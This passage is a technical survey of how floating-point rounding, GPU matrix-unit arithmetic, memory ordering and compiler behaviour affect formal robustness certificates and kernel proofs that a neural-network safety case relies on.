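The true drop is usually smaller than L × ε because L is calculated from the worst case at every layer. CROWN's conservative bounds absorbed the rounding errors, and this slack nearly did the same on Murray's three unmodified float32 networks, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The only false certificates he found were at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. When the same networks ran in float16, the radii rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³, and the top of that range is more than two grey levels of a single pixel.

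Altered weights were more dangerous. The rigged MNIST network had 24 false certificates at the standard radius. Similar changes to networks for Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 produced 204 and 370, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates issued. These counts are minimums, since the search could have missed some. The risk is lower for a developer who trained the weights than for one who downloaded them from a stranger.

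Increasing L wouldn't solve the problem, because a network that rounds isn't a Lipschitz function in any useful sense. For example, the function x + 2²⁴ has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in exact arithmetic. In float32, when x is 1, the result rounds to 2²⁴. When x is the next float32 number, about 0.00000012 higher, the result rounds to 2²⁴ + 2. L would have to be about 17 million to cover this jump from a single addition, and hardly anything would pass the check.

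Murray therefore keeps L for the exact network and bounds the rounding separately. To show that the deployed network gives some neighbour x′ the same label, the proof takes three steps:

1. The exact margin at x may be smaller than the margin the chip computed there, by at most an amount E₁.
2. The exact margin at x′ may be smaller than the exact margin at x, by at most L × ε.
3. The margin the chip computes at x′ may be smaller than the exact margin there, by at most an amount E₂.

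The new check subtracts all three:

computed margin at x − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

In the example, L × ε uses up 1.5 of the margin of 2, so the image stays certified only if E₁ and E₂ total less than 0.5. E₂ has to hold for every input within ε, because x′ could be any of them.

The certifier calculates both amounts one layer at a time. If D is the largest possible rounding error in the numbers entering a layer, the largest possible error in the numbers leaving it is α × D + β. The factor α is the most by which the layer can amplify an error it receives, and β is the new error from the layer's own arithmetic. β includes γₙ multiplied by the size of the layer's inputs, so larger inputs require a larger allowance for rounding. The certifier also checks that nothing can overflow at each layer, because the bound wouldn't apply if it did.

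The total error bound is very cautious because the worst-case assumptions compound across layers. Before deployment, a developer can reduce E₁ by running the network on x in both float32 and float64 and measuring the difference. The certifier then adds a tiny bound for float64's own rounding errors. E₂ remains a calculated bound because nobody can measure every neighbour, though the float64 run also provides better estimates of the size of the numbers in each layer.

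The new certifier rejected every false certificate that the earlier searches had found. It certified nothing at all on the rigged networks.

### What the guarantee costs

Researchers usually score a certifier by *verified robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and the certifier certifies. The table gives this figure for Murray's certifier and for GPUPoly, an earlier verifier that also accounts for rounding. EMNIST is a set of handwritten characters, used here in versions with 62 and 47 classes.

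| Test set | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, float32 | Murray, float32 with measurement | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, adapted for float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
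| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

The allowance for rounding barely reduces verified accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it removes more than half of the verified accuracy, and measurement recovers just over half of that loss. The loss is larger on CIFAR-10 because its images are large inputs with a small radius. The typical distance of an input from zero is 207 times the radius on CIFAR-10 and 35 times on the 62-class EMNIST task. β grows with that distance, while L × ε grows only with the radius. The depth and width of the CIFAR-10 network don't explain the loss, because the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than a point.

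Network size has some effect. When Murray widened a five-layer network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer on a particle-physics task, the share of inputs that lost their certificates to rounding rose from 0.42% to 5.93%. With measurement, the share was 1.4% or less.

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) presents GPUPoly, a verifier designed for much larger networks. It can certify a 34-layer image classifier with about a million neurons in roughly 35 milliseconds. Its bounds are meant to cover every rounding mode and order of execution, so GPUPoly replaces numbers with intervals and moves each term of a sum outward to the next floating-point number before adding it. This doubles the memory it needs and more than doubles the number of operations.

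That allowance can be too small for a long sum, because the rule widens each term only once, however many additions the term goes through. Suppose the sum is ten 1s, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. In float32, GPUPoly's rule gives the interval [6, 15], but a chip that starts from 2²⁴ rounds away all ten 1s and returns 0. The order-independent bound allows an error of about 24 for the same sum, which is enough. Szász and colleagues didn't test GPUPoly, but they did test DeepPoly, the method it implements, and DeepPoly missed their third network. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order varies, despite explicit claims to the contrary.

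In the table, the loss within each tool is more informative than the gap between them, because GPUPoly limits the change to each pixel separately and Murray gave it a smaller set of neighbours to check. Because GPUPoly's own float32 mode certified almost nothing outside MNIST, Murray adapted its float64 mode in a way that undercounts float32 rounding, which favours GPUPoly. But all five networks had training intended to make Lipschitz certificates easy, which favours Murray's certifier. In float64, neither tool lost any certificates to rounding.

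Murray's certifier is practically sound only if its assumptions hold. It handles fully connected networks with ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and never rounds. The image classifiers have eight to twelve hidden layers of at most 512 neurons each. The theory doesn't yet cover activation functions that round, or the shortcut connections that many large networks use. Murray leaves fused operations, specialised kernels and low-precision accelerators to future work.

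Murray proved the theorems in Rocq, a proof checker, but the certifier that produced these results is a separate, unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines. Murray discloses that generative AI wrote it under his direction. Its exact-arithmetic core gives the same outputs as an earlier, formally verified certifier on three networks, but the new code for rounding has had only a careful audit. The machine-checked proof also assumes that the chip adds products one after another, and the extension to other orders relies on the textbook bound. A safety case that uses these certificates should list both points as assumptions.

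### Fixing the order, checking the code or using integers

A developer can also fix the order of additions instead of covering every order. A verifier that follows the same order as the chip can use intervals without the allowance for other orders, so its bounds can be tighter. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions of this kind. But the verifier must match every detail of the arithmetic. This is realistic for a small network in C on a single processor core, where the developer wrote the addition loop. It is much harder with a closed GPU library, which may use a different order for a different batch size or after an update.

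Verifying the software itself is more ambitious. The developer writes the network as a C program and gives it to a general-purpose verifier that models each floating-point operation. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 problems, ranging from single functions to whole networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11% of the problems, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time, even with 15 minutes of processor time per problem.

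Most of these tools improved markedly after an earlier version of the benchmark came out, so the results may soon be out of date. The proof also applies only to that C program. When Manino and colleagues converted two sets of ONNX networks to C, which meant choosing an order of operations, the known counterexamples for 2 of 208 unsafe properties no longer worked. A GPU kernel for the same network would be a different program and would need its own proof.

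Integers avoid the problem of order, because integer addition gives the same result in any order unless it overflows. Fixed-point arithmetic represents fractions as integers with an agreed scale, such as counting in sixteenths. Overflow is often easy to rule out. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size, so 4,096 of them total at most about 67 million, and a 32-bit integer can hold more than 2 billion. The network still has to round when it converts each total back to 8 bits, but it can use a fixed rule that the verifier copies exactly.

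Jia and Rinard suggest a related approach for chips that compute in floating point. If every input and weight in a layer is a multiple of 1/16, the exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the chip's error is below 1/512, rounding its result to the nearest 1/256 recovers the exact sum. This works even with the less accurate Winograd method, but somebody still has to show that the error stays below 1/512.

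Both approaches change the network. The developer has to train or convert it for coarse numbers, which may reduce its accuracy, and then verify the resulting version. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that there was much less research on training and verifying such networks than on training and verifying ordinary ones. Exact arithmetic removes the rounding errors, but verification can still be slow because there is an enormous number of inputs to consider.

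For a small network in float32, Murray's approach currently needs the least information about the chip, since it works for any order of addition. For a small embedded device, integers are probably the simplest choice if the network remains accurate enough. In either case, the certificate should come with an explicit list of what the implementation must do, as Jia and Rinard asked of sound verifiers. For Murray's certifier, that list includes using float32 throughout, rounding to nearest after every operation, and not converting very small results to zero. He has worked out a version that allows such conversion, but hasn't checked its proof by machine.

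None of these methods has produced useful certificates for a large network that keeps its totals in a 16-bit floating-point format. In float16, neither Murray's certifier nor the adapted GPUPoly certified anything on any network tested. Murray expects that modelling chips that multiply in float16 and add in float32 would make certificates possible for 16-bit networks, but the proofs would need an accurate description of how the matrix unit rounds.

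## Establishing what the matrix units compute

The order-independent bound behind Murray's certificates assumes that a chip rounds to the nearest float32 number after every addition. Most matrix units instead add several products in one step. IEEE 754, the standard that fixes how a single addition or multiplication must round, doesn't specify how to compute such sums. Newer standards for short formats don't require a particular method either. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) point out in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* that the Open Compute Project standardises 8-bit formats but not the arithmetic on them, and that a draft IEEE standard for machine learning makes its rules for long sums optional.

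Chip makers document little about the internal widths and rounding of their matrix units. Researchers have therefore worked them out from the outside, by finding inputs for which rival designs would give different answers. According to Khattak and Mikaitis, an NVIDIA unit with 16-bit inputs works roughly like this:

1. It multiplies each pair of inputs exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and the running total.
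3. It shifts every other term to the right until the binary points line up, and drops any bits that fall past a fixed position.
4. It adds the terms as if they were integers, so the order no longer matters.
5. It cuts the total down to a float32 number.

Float32 stores 23 bits after the binary point. Some units keep one or two more in step 3, called extra alignment bits, but the V100, NVIDIA's 2017 data-centre chip, keeps none. Suppose one product is 1, while the other three products and the running total are each just under 2⁻²³. These four terms are lost in step 3, so the model of the V100 returns 1, although the true sum is about 1 + 2⁻²¹. The error is about 8u, where u is float32's unit roundoff, and exceeds the order-independent bound of about 5u for five terms.

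### Telling designs apart

*Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* (Fasi, Higham and colleagues, 2021) reported that the units round toward zero, meaning that when a result falls between two adjacent representable numbers, they return the one with the smaller absolute value. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (Valpey et al., 2025) disputed this finding. The sum of 2 and −2⁻⁴⁰ illustrates how the possible designs differ. The exact sum is slightly below 2, between the adjacent float32 values 2 − 2⁻²³ and 2.

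| Design | Answer |
|---|---|
| Adds exactly, then rounds toward zero | 2 − 2⁻²³ |
| Adds exactly, then rounds to nearest | 2 |
| Drops low bits first, then adds | 2 |

A chip that returned 2 couldn't be adding exactly and then rounding toward zero, but it could have either of the other two designs.

A test from Khattak and Mikaitis can rule out both designs that add exactly. They had a V100 add 2.25, 2⁻²³ and 2⁻²³. The exact sum, 2.25 + 2⁻²², is a float32 number, so a unit that adds exactly must return it whatever its rounding mode. When the 2.25 was the product of 1 and 2.25, the V100 returned 2.25 because it had dropped both small terms before adding.

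But when the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5, the V100 gave the exact answer. The unit takes a product's exponent from its two factors and doesn't adjust it afterwards. Both factors of 1.5 have exponent 0, so the small terms are just large enough to keep. When 2.25 is itself a factor, it has exponent 1, which moves the cut-off up by one bit. A hardware model that treats the unit's answer as a function of the products alone is therefore wrong, even if it models the rounding correctly.

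The disagreement with Fasi and colleagues is narrow, since in both accounts the unit discards bits instead of rounding to nearest. Mikaitis worked on both studies, and he and Khattak call the earlier findings largely consistent with theirs. But the difference matters for a proof, because a hardware model that rounds exact sums toward zero would exclude an answer that real chips give.

Valpey et al. wrote the designs as logical formulas and used an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such formulas, to find inputs on which two designs differ. This meant they didn't have to devise every test by hand, but Khattak and Mikaitis note that the solver's running time can't be predicted. Valpey et al. also used the formulas to show that a newer multiplication algorithm, designed to be more accurate than an older one, is less accurate for some inputs.

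### From tests to a model

Targeted tests find only the features that somebody thought to look for. Khattak and Mikaitis therefore use them only to build a first software model, then run the model and the chip on large batches of random inputs. They inspect any mismatches, revise the model and repeat until none remain. They drew ten million sets of inputs for each of several ranges of magnitude and added special cases such as infinities. They couldn't test every combination, because sixteen pairs of 8-bit numbers already allow about 10⁷⁷.

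The first random batches exposed the 1.5 × 1.5 effect, which earlier studies had missed. To see how much such omissions matter, Khattak and Mikaitis rebuilt older models from their published descriptions and compared them with the chips on 100,000 random float16 inputs. The V100 model from Hickmann and Bradford's *Experimental Analysis of Matrix Multiplication Functional Units* (2019) differed from the chip on 55.4% of the inputs. A model based only on Khattak and Mikaitis's own targeted tests differed on 22.5% for the V100, 15.5% for the A100 and 13% for the H100, while the refined models matched the chips on every input.

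Those refined models had needed a further correction. The University of Leeds announced in *New preprint: Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* that version 0.2 of the software matched the GPUs exactly in all tested scenarios. Ivan Komarov, a user of the software, reported that the models and the chips disagreed on some inputs involving extremely small numbers in bfloat16 and in a 19-bit NVIDIA format. An A100 normally aligns terms with the largest one, but when every product is below about 2⁻¹³², it aligns them to a fixed position. In one test, four products add up to exactly 2⁻¹⁴⁹, the smallest positive number in float32, but the A100 returns 0.

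Networks rarely depend on numbers that small, so the error probably affected few users. It was also easy to miss, because the uncorrected A100 model failed on only 0.006% of cases in a range of tiny inputs chosen to expose the error, and on none in a neighbouring range. The announcement's claim about tested scenarios could therefore be true even though the model was wrong.

Larger samples help, within limits. If ten million random inputs produce no mismatch, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the mismatch rate is below about 3 in 10 million. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, 16 products at a time, takes about 4.3 billion steps, so a rate just under that limit would still produce over a thousand mismatches. The rule also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, and a network's inputs are not. Khattak and Mikaitis argue that their sample is sufficient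 because the design is simple, and a unit that drops low bits has few odd cases. That is plausible, but the same argument would have supported the model that Komarov corrected.

### NVIDIA's chips by generation

The refined models give these values for sums that end in float32:

| Generation | Inputs | Bits kept after the binary point | Extra alignment bits | Products per step | Final rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
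| Volta (V100) | float16 | 23 | 0 | 4 | Truncates |
| Ampere (A100), Ada (L40S) | 16-bit | 24 | 1 | 8 | Truncates |
| Hopper (H100), Blackwell (B200) | 16-bit | 25 | 2 | 16 | Truncates |
| Ada (L40S) | 8-bit | 13 | −10 | 16 | Truncates |
| Hopper (H100) | 8-bit | 13 | −10 | 32 | Truncates |
| Blackwell (B200) | 8-bit | 25 | 2 | 32 | Truncates |

When the output is float16, the matrix units round to nearest. In float64, the A100 and its data-centre successors follow IEEE 754 and add one product at a time.

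The 8-bit rows for Ada and Hopper are the most worrying for a proof. The instruction returns a float32 number, but the unit keeps only 13 bits while it lines up the terms. If one product is 1 and 31 others are each 2⁻¹⁴, the true sum is about 1.0019, but by this model an H100 returns 1. That error is about a thousand times larger than the order-independent bound for float32. DeepSeek's V3 technical report addresses the same limitation on the H800, another Hopper chip.

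An H100 has a second way to multiply 8-bit numbers. If a program uses a different PTX instruction, the compiled code converts the inputs to float16 and sends them through the 16-bit unit, which keeps 25 bits. This method splits the 32 products into two interleaved groups and rounds to nearest when it adds the running total. "8-bit arithmetic on an H100" could mean either method, so a safety case has to specify the instruction in its configuration.

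Keeping more bits doesn't guarantee a more accurate result. Khattak and Mikaitis used their models to simulate a method that builds high-precision products out of float16 pieces. For sums of a million terms, the simulated V100's error was about 100 times smaller than the simulated B200's. They suspect the cause is the B200's final truncation, which always rounds the total toward zero. The error shrank when they made the simulated B200 round to nearest instead, but they leave a fuller explanation to later work.

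No known test establishes whether the A100 has a fourth carry bit. Each step adds nine terms, eight products and the running total, and the sum can need four more bits on the left than any one term. Tests detect three of these carry bits. Khattak and Mikaitis infer the fourth from the size of the sum, because no numerical test confirms it unless they assume that the unit never adjusts a partial total midway. Nobody has shown that a unit with the fourth bit would always give the same results as one that adjusts partial totals instead. If they did, a premise about results would hold for either design.

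### AMD chips and TPUs

Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, applied the same method to three generations of AMD's data-centre chips and refined the models on ten million sets of random inputs. For float16, the three generations add in very different ways:

- The MI100 adds four products and the running total exactly, then rounds once to nearest.
- The MI210 and MI250 add four products in pairs and round to nearest after each addition. They also treat any float16 input smaller than 2⁻¹⁴, about 0.00006, as zero.
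- The MI300 series adds eight products with one extra alignment bit and drops the bits that don't fit. It then adds the running total, and if it has to shift that total, it rounds it down. The final result rounds to nearest.

Rounding down makes the MI300 treat positive and negative numbers differently. If a product is 1 and the running total is 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵, the chip returns 1. If both are negated, it returns −(1 + 2⁻²³). A verifier that saved time by assuming that negating every term in a sum only negates the result would be unsound on this chip.

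With float32 inputs, all three generations add one product at a time and round to nearest. This comes closer than the other arithmetic described here to what Murray's theorems assume for float32, although the unit fuses each multiplication with the addition that follows.

*MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research, simulates the matrix units of ten GPU architectures, including some of the same hardware. Khattak and colleagues found that its code agrees with their measurements but that the paper's description differs slightly. For one step on the MI300, the paper gives 31 bits, while the code and the chip use 32. Khattak and colleagues also contradict an earlier study, which had reported three extra alignment bits on the MI100. Agreement between two separately written programs is better evidence than either alone. A safety case should cite a specific version of the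 code, since the descriptions in the papers can be wrong.

Khattak and colleagues had no access to AMD's next generation, CDNA 4, and none of these models covers Google's TPUs. *Mass Matrix Assembly on Tensor Cores for Implicit Particle-In-Cell Methods* (2026) groups TPUs and Intel's AMX units with NVIDIA's and AMD's because they all offer the same basic operation, but sharing an operation doesn't determine how they round. A team deploying on TPUs would need a statement of the arithmetic from Google, or its own tests. Intel published such a statement in 2018, in the white paper *BFLOAT16 – Hardware Numerics Definition*.

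### From one instruction to a whole kernel

A large matrix multiplication chains many of these steps, so its result also depends on how the kernel arranges them. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) identifies which settings affect the bits of the result.

| Setting in a matrix multiplication | Effect |
|---|---|
| Number of products per matrix instruction | Changes the result |
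| Where the kernel cuts a long sum into parts for different thread blocks | Changes the result |
| Number format of the partial sums | Changes the result |
| Whether a short leftover piece comes first or last | Changes the result |
| Size of the output tile that each thread block computes | Speed only |
| Number of products that each turn of the main loop handles | Speed only |
| How far ahead the loop loads its data | Speed only |

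The "speed only" entries assume that the compiler doesn't change the chain of additions, and they don't apply to every kernel. In attention, the operation that lets a language model relate words to one another, a common kernel processes the text in blocks and rescales its running total at each boundary. Changing the block size therefore changes where rounding occurs.

cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed matrix library, chooses most of these settings for its users. Yang and colleagues recovered the settings by placing 1,024, −1,024 and the much smaller 2⁻¹⁵ in a sum whose other terms were zero. The small number is lost to rounding if it is added to a total that still contains the 1,024, but kept if the large pair cancels in a separate partial sum. In a sum of 576 terms, they put the small number first and moved the large pair through the later positions. The small number was kept once the pair reached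 position 192 and lost again only at position 383, which showed that the library had split the sum into three parts of 192 terms.

They rebuilt the library's float16 multiplication from such tests and compared their version with the original on a GB300, a Blackwell chip, for 110,813 random matrix shapes. The results matched bit for bit on all but 60 shapes, where a bug in cuBLAS caused the mismatch. When both matrices contain only ones and each sum has 8,648 terms, every entry should be 8,648, but the library returned 8,640. It had divided 135 blocks of 64 terms among nine thread blocks and omitted the last eight terms. This error of 8 exceeds the order-independent bound of about 4.5, so even a certifier that accounts for rounding would have missed it. The bug also affects the GB200 and H100, though PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication doesn't call the faulty routine.

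Yang and colleagues also wrote a static checker, which compares two compiled kernels without running them. It reads their PTX, or AMD's equivalent, and works out the tree of additions behind each output. It classes the kernels as equivalent only if the trees match. Across 51,152 configurations on the GB300, every pair it classed as equivalent returned identical bytes. The checker can also separate kernels whose outputs are identical. For one attention kernel, it sorted the configurations into 2,655 groups, although their outputs fell into only 266.

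If two kernels pass this checker, they return the same bits, so numerical evidence about one applies to the other. Both could be inaccurate, for example if they both omit the last eight terms. The checker also stops at the assembly code, so a safety case still has to assume that the translation into machine code is faithful.

The checker's theory assumes that a matrix instruction adds its products exactly and rounds once, which the 2.25 test contradicts. The assumption is probably harmless for comparing kernels, since two kernels that pass the same groups of products to the same instruction will get the same answer however it rounds. Using the assumption to bound the size of an error would be a serious mistake.

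### What a safety case can claim

A safety case that relies on Khattak and Mikaitis's model of the H100 can cite the bit-for-bit agreement between the model and the tested chips on the stated inputs, for a named instruction, input format and compiler version, but not as proof that an H100 computes what the model computes on every input. NVIDIA could support that stronger claim, because it has the circuit design and could confirm the widths and rounding rules. Without such confirmation, the premise record should list the agreement as a test, and the step from the tested inputs to all others as a bare assumption.

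A team can make that assumption easier to defend by weakening it. In the H100 model for 16-bit inputs, each shifted term loses less than one unit in the 25th place after the binary point. A certifier could allow each term to lose four times as much, which would still cover a chip that keeps one bit fewer than the model. The certificates would need a wider margin, but a mismatch in the last bit would no longer refute the assumption. The weaker assumption covers only the instruction's rounding, so the claim that the library adds every product needs its own evidence, such as tests that multiply matrices of ones in every shape the network uses.

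## Checking memory ordering and the path from kernel to chip

A bound on the rounding error of a sum helps only if every product reaches the total exactly once. On a GPU, that also depends on threads reading one another's partial sums at the right time.

Programmers often coordinate threads with a flag. One thread writes its partial sum and then sets the flag, and another thread checks the flag before it reads the sum. The *message-passing test* checks whether a machine keeps these steps in order. It is one of many litmus tests, which are very short programs that each look for one surprising result:

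- Thread A writes 42 to `data`, then writes 1 to `flag`. Both locations held 0 before.
- Thread B reads `flag`, then reads `data`.

On a GPU, B may read 1 from `flag` and still read 0 from `data`, where most people would expect 42. A compiler can cause this by swapping A's two writes, which makes no difference to A. The chip can cause it too. Koska, Koska and Koska (2026), in *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness*, note that NVIDIA's hardware issues a thread's instructions in order, but memory accesses may still complete or become visible out of order.

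In PTX, programmers can rule out the old value with a *fence*, an instruction that orders the memory accesses on either side of it. Thread A needs a `fence.acq_rel` between its two writes, and thread B needs another between its two reads. Both must also access `flag` with instructions meant for communication between threads, such as PTX's "relaxed" reads and writes. Each of these instructions has a scope, which is `cta` for threads in the same block, `gpu` for threads anywhere on the chip, or `sys` if other GPUs or the CPU take part.

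The table shows what B can read from `data` after it has read 1 from `flag`.

| Instructions used | A and B in the same block | A and B in different blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reads and writes, no fences | 0 or 42 | 0 or 42 |
| Fences and flag accesses with `cta` scope | 42 | 0 or 42 |
| Fences and flag accesses with `gpu` scope | 42 | 42 |

A scope that is too narrow is easy to miss because the code works whenever a test puts both threads in one block. *GPUMC* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) calls this mistake a heterogeneous race. It analyses the same pattern under the rules of a version of C++ with scopes, which also allow the old value only if the threads are in different blocks.

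### NVIDIA's memory model

The first memory-ordering rules for GPUs came from experiments. For *GPU Concurrency* (2015), Alglave and colleagues ran litmus tests on GPUs and saw behaviour that contradicted published programming assumptions. *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) dates the first empirical GPU memory model to that work.

Lustig, Sahasrabuddhe and Giroux published NVIDIA's formal model of PTX in 2019. It takes a finished run, meaning a list of the reads and writes each thread performed, and checks whether a few rules allow the values the threads read. Under one of these, the causality rule, the right fences in the message-passing test place A's write to `data` before B's read, so B can't get an older value. The model doesn't cover branches or loops, so anyone who wants to verify a whole kernel has to add them.

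In 2022, Lustig, Cooksey and Giroux extended the model to cover different paths to memory, which PTX calls proxies. Ordinary reads and writes use one proxy, and the unit that copies blocks of data in the background uses another. The usual ordering rules don't apply between proxies. Before a thread uses weights from a background copy, it needs a proxy fence or a wait that PTX defines as covering the copy. Without either, the thread may multiply by the buffer's old contents.

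A published memory model gives a safety case the vendor's own statement of what the hardware may do, which NVIDIA doesn't provide for its matrix units. The case still needs evidence that a chip obeys the model, and a litmus test that finds no violations supports this only for the chips and drivers tested and the orderings that occurred. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues cite GPUHarbor, a large testing project from 2023, as evidence that such tests still find violations.

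### Proving that a kernel has no data races

A *data race* occurs when two operations access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing guarantees their order. The operations usually belong to different threads, but on recent GPUs they can belong to the same one, because a thread can start a matrix multiplication in the background and read the result before it is ready.

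GPUVerify, a tool from Imperial College London and Microsoft Research, shows how a program can rule out races among thousands of threads. Donaldson (2026), who worked on it, describes two ideas behind it:

1. If threads synchronise only at barriers, where they all wait for one another, a kernel without races gives the same result under every schedule. The tool can therefore check a single schedule.
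2. A race always involves two threads. The tool can therefore check an arbitrary pair and assume almost nothing about what the others wrote.

Together they turn the kernel into an ordinary sequential program, which an SMT solver can check. The second idea also causes GPUVerify to raise false alarms for kernels that are safe only because of the particular values that other threads wrote.

GPUVerify's method doesn't suit the message-passing test, because the test's flag works without a barrier. GPUMC, built by Chakraborty and colleagues, covers such code. It explores every result that the memory rules allow, so it can find the old value of `data` and the scope that caused it. It can also repair some scope errors automatically and detect threads stuck waiting at different barriers. However, the number of possible runs can grow exponentially with the number of threads. GPUMC also uses the memory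 rules of scoped C++, so a safety case would need a further argument to apply its results to PTX.

### Proving that a kernel computes the right function

A kernel with no races can still give a wrong result, for instance if it leaves out the last eight terms of a sum. Equivalence checkers test for such errors by comparing an optimised kernel with a simple reference version.

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, which checks whether two kernels are equivalent. Volta runs the PTX of both kernels with symbols instead of numbers, so each output becomes a formula in the inputs. If it finds no race or deadlock under one schedule, a theorem guarantees that every other schedule gives the same formula. Volta then checks whether the two kernels' formulas are equal for all real numbers.

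Driscoll and colleagues used Volta to verify seven matrix multiplication kernels from a popular tutorial, several versions of FlashAttention (a fast way to compute attention), and an AI-written convolution that ran at 180% of PyTorch's speed. Volta accepted the first four kernels in an NVIDIA tutorial on fast sums and found races in the last three, which rely on the threads of a warp running in step. It also detected five races that developers had already fixed in OpenMM, a molecular simulation package, and Megatron-LM, a library for training large language models.

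Another bug they found shows why passing tests on current chips isn't enough. In one kernel, 64 threads read from an array of 48 elements. On three generations of NVIDIA hardware, the extra reads returned zeros and the program ran normally, but the next generation isn't guaranteed to behave the same way. NVIDIA's own checking tool may not report the problem.

Volta works only when the sizes, branches and memory addresses are known in advance. It doesn't support kernels that copy data in the background, as most of the fastest kernels now do. It also compares only the first thread block of each kernel.

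*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam et al., 2026) extends this approach to background operations. These operations use a barrier that counts the bytes still in transit and opens when the count reaches zero. Suppose a thread announces and starts one copy, then does the same for a second. If the first copy finishes before the thread announces the second, the count reaches zero early, the barrier opens, and the matrix unit may read data that hasn't arrived. SentryWard checks that no schedule allows this, then checks for races and compares the kernel with a reference.

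Wu and colleagues tried it on 189 configurations of kernels from 12 widely used libraries and compilers, including PyTorch, vLLM and NVIDIA's CUTLASS. They had a PyTorch version as the reference for 180 of the configurations.

| Result | Configurations |
|---|---|
| Verified | 105 |
| Flagged for a possible error | 64 |
| Unsupported, because branches or loops depend on the data | 17 |
| Not proved equivalent, with a real error on inspection | 2 |
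| Out of time or memory | 1 |

Developers have fixed several of the flagged problems in CUTLASS, vLLM, FlashInfer and FlashMLA, though not every flag is a confirmed bug. The FlashMLA kernel had passed all 1,534 of its tests on a B200, but 637 failed when Wu and colleagues added a delay before one read. With an extra barrier, the kernel passed them all despite the delay.

SentryWard assumes that every write is visible to all threads as soon as it happens. The message-passing test can't fail under this assumption, so SentryWard could pass a kernel that is missing a fence. Wu and colleagues also used the tool to delete synchronisation it found redundant, which made kernels up to 15% faster, though the median gain was only 1%. Some of the deleted instructions might be necessary on a real chip or with inputs of another size, so there is little reason to accept that risk for extra speed in a safety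 case.

### PTX in Lean

Koska and colleagues kept much more of the memory model. They formalised PTX, including rules for background copies and proxies, in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Their version allows more behaviours where NVIDIA's documents are ambiguous, and it leaves out two of NVIDIA's rules. Both choices make the hardware premise easier to support.

They used it to verify simple kernels for matrix multiplication, FlashAttention and a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each piece of text to one of several small networks. They also proved that each kernel has at least one complete run that satisfies the model, which guards against contradictory rules.

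The proofs cover 454 PTX instructions in 34,034 lines, about 75 lines per instruction. AI models helped write the proofs, but nobody has to trust those models because Lean checks every step. A reviewer still has to trust both the statement of what each kernel should compute and the 2,629 lines that define the hardware model.

Koska and colleagues wrote the PTX by hand to keep it simple, but compilers usually produce code that is harder to verify. The theorems show that a kernel's answer is right if the kernel finishes, but not that it will finish. They cover one GPU running one kernel at a time and exclude reads through a cache that the PTX memory model leaves out.

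TxVerify, which Wu and colleagues mention among related work, also aims to prove termination. Its Lean proofs share a core of PTX rules and list further assumptions for each kernel. That format would suit a safety case because each assumption could become a premise record with its own evidence.

### Real numbers in kernel proofs

Volta, SentryWard and the Lean proofs all treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. Driscoll and colleagues explain that most optimisations change the order of arithmetic, so an optimised kernel almost never matches its reference bit for bit. A checker that required identical bits would reject nearly every useful kernel.

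Proving that a kernel matches its specification over the reals doesn't guarantee that its floating-point output is accurate. Suppose a kernel should return x but computes (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴. The two formulas are equal over the reals, but in float32 the kernel returns 0 when x is 1. Requiring equality over the reals can also be too strict. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues couldn't verify a kernel that replaced an exponential with a close approximation, because the two functions differ over the reals, even though the result might have been accurate enough.

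These proofs can still show that a kernel omits no terms, which a rounding bound needs. SentryWard checks that a kernel includes each term of a sum exactly as often as the reference does. A check of that kind would expose an error like the missing terms in cuBLAS, and a safety case could combine it with a separate bound for the rounding in the kernel's own formula. However, NVIDIA ships cuBLAS without source code or PTX, so outsiders can't run such a verifier on it.

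### From PTX to machine code

All of these proofs stop at PTX, which NVIDIA's compiler, ptxas, then turns into machine code called SASS. Koska and colleagues explicitly assume that both ptxas and the hardware implement PTX correctly.

When Donaldson gave talks about GPUVerify, people often asked whether he could trust the GPU compiler. One of his students later built a tool that generates random programs in OpenCL, another language for GPUs, and compares the results from different compilers. It found more than 50 compiler bugs, most of them in commercial products. Those results aren't about ptxas, but they make it hard to assume without evidence that a GPU compiler is correct. A bug in a compiler for Google's TPUs has also affected a deployed language model.

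A compiler can also hide a mistake in the kernel. In one CUTLASS example, SentryWard found that threads could release some memory before they finished reading it. The compiler in CUDA 13.2 happens to add the missing wait, so the machine code is correct even though the PTX isn't. Another version might not add it, so tests of the compiled kernel would pass today but could fail after a compiler update, with no change to the source.

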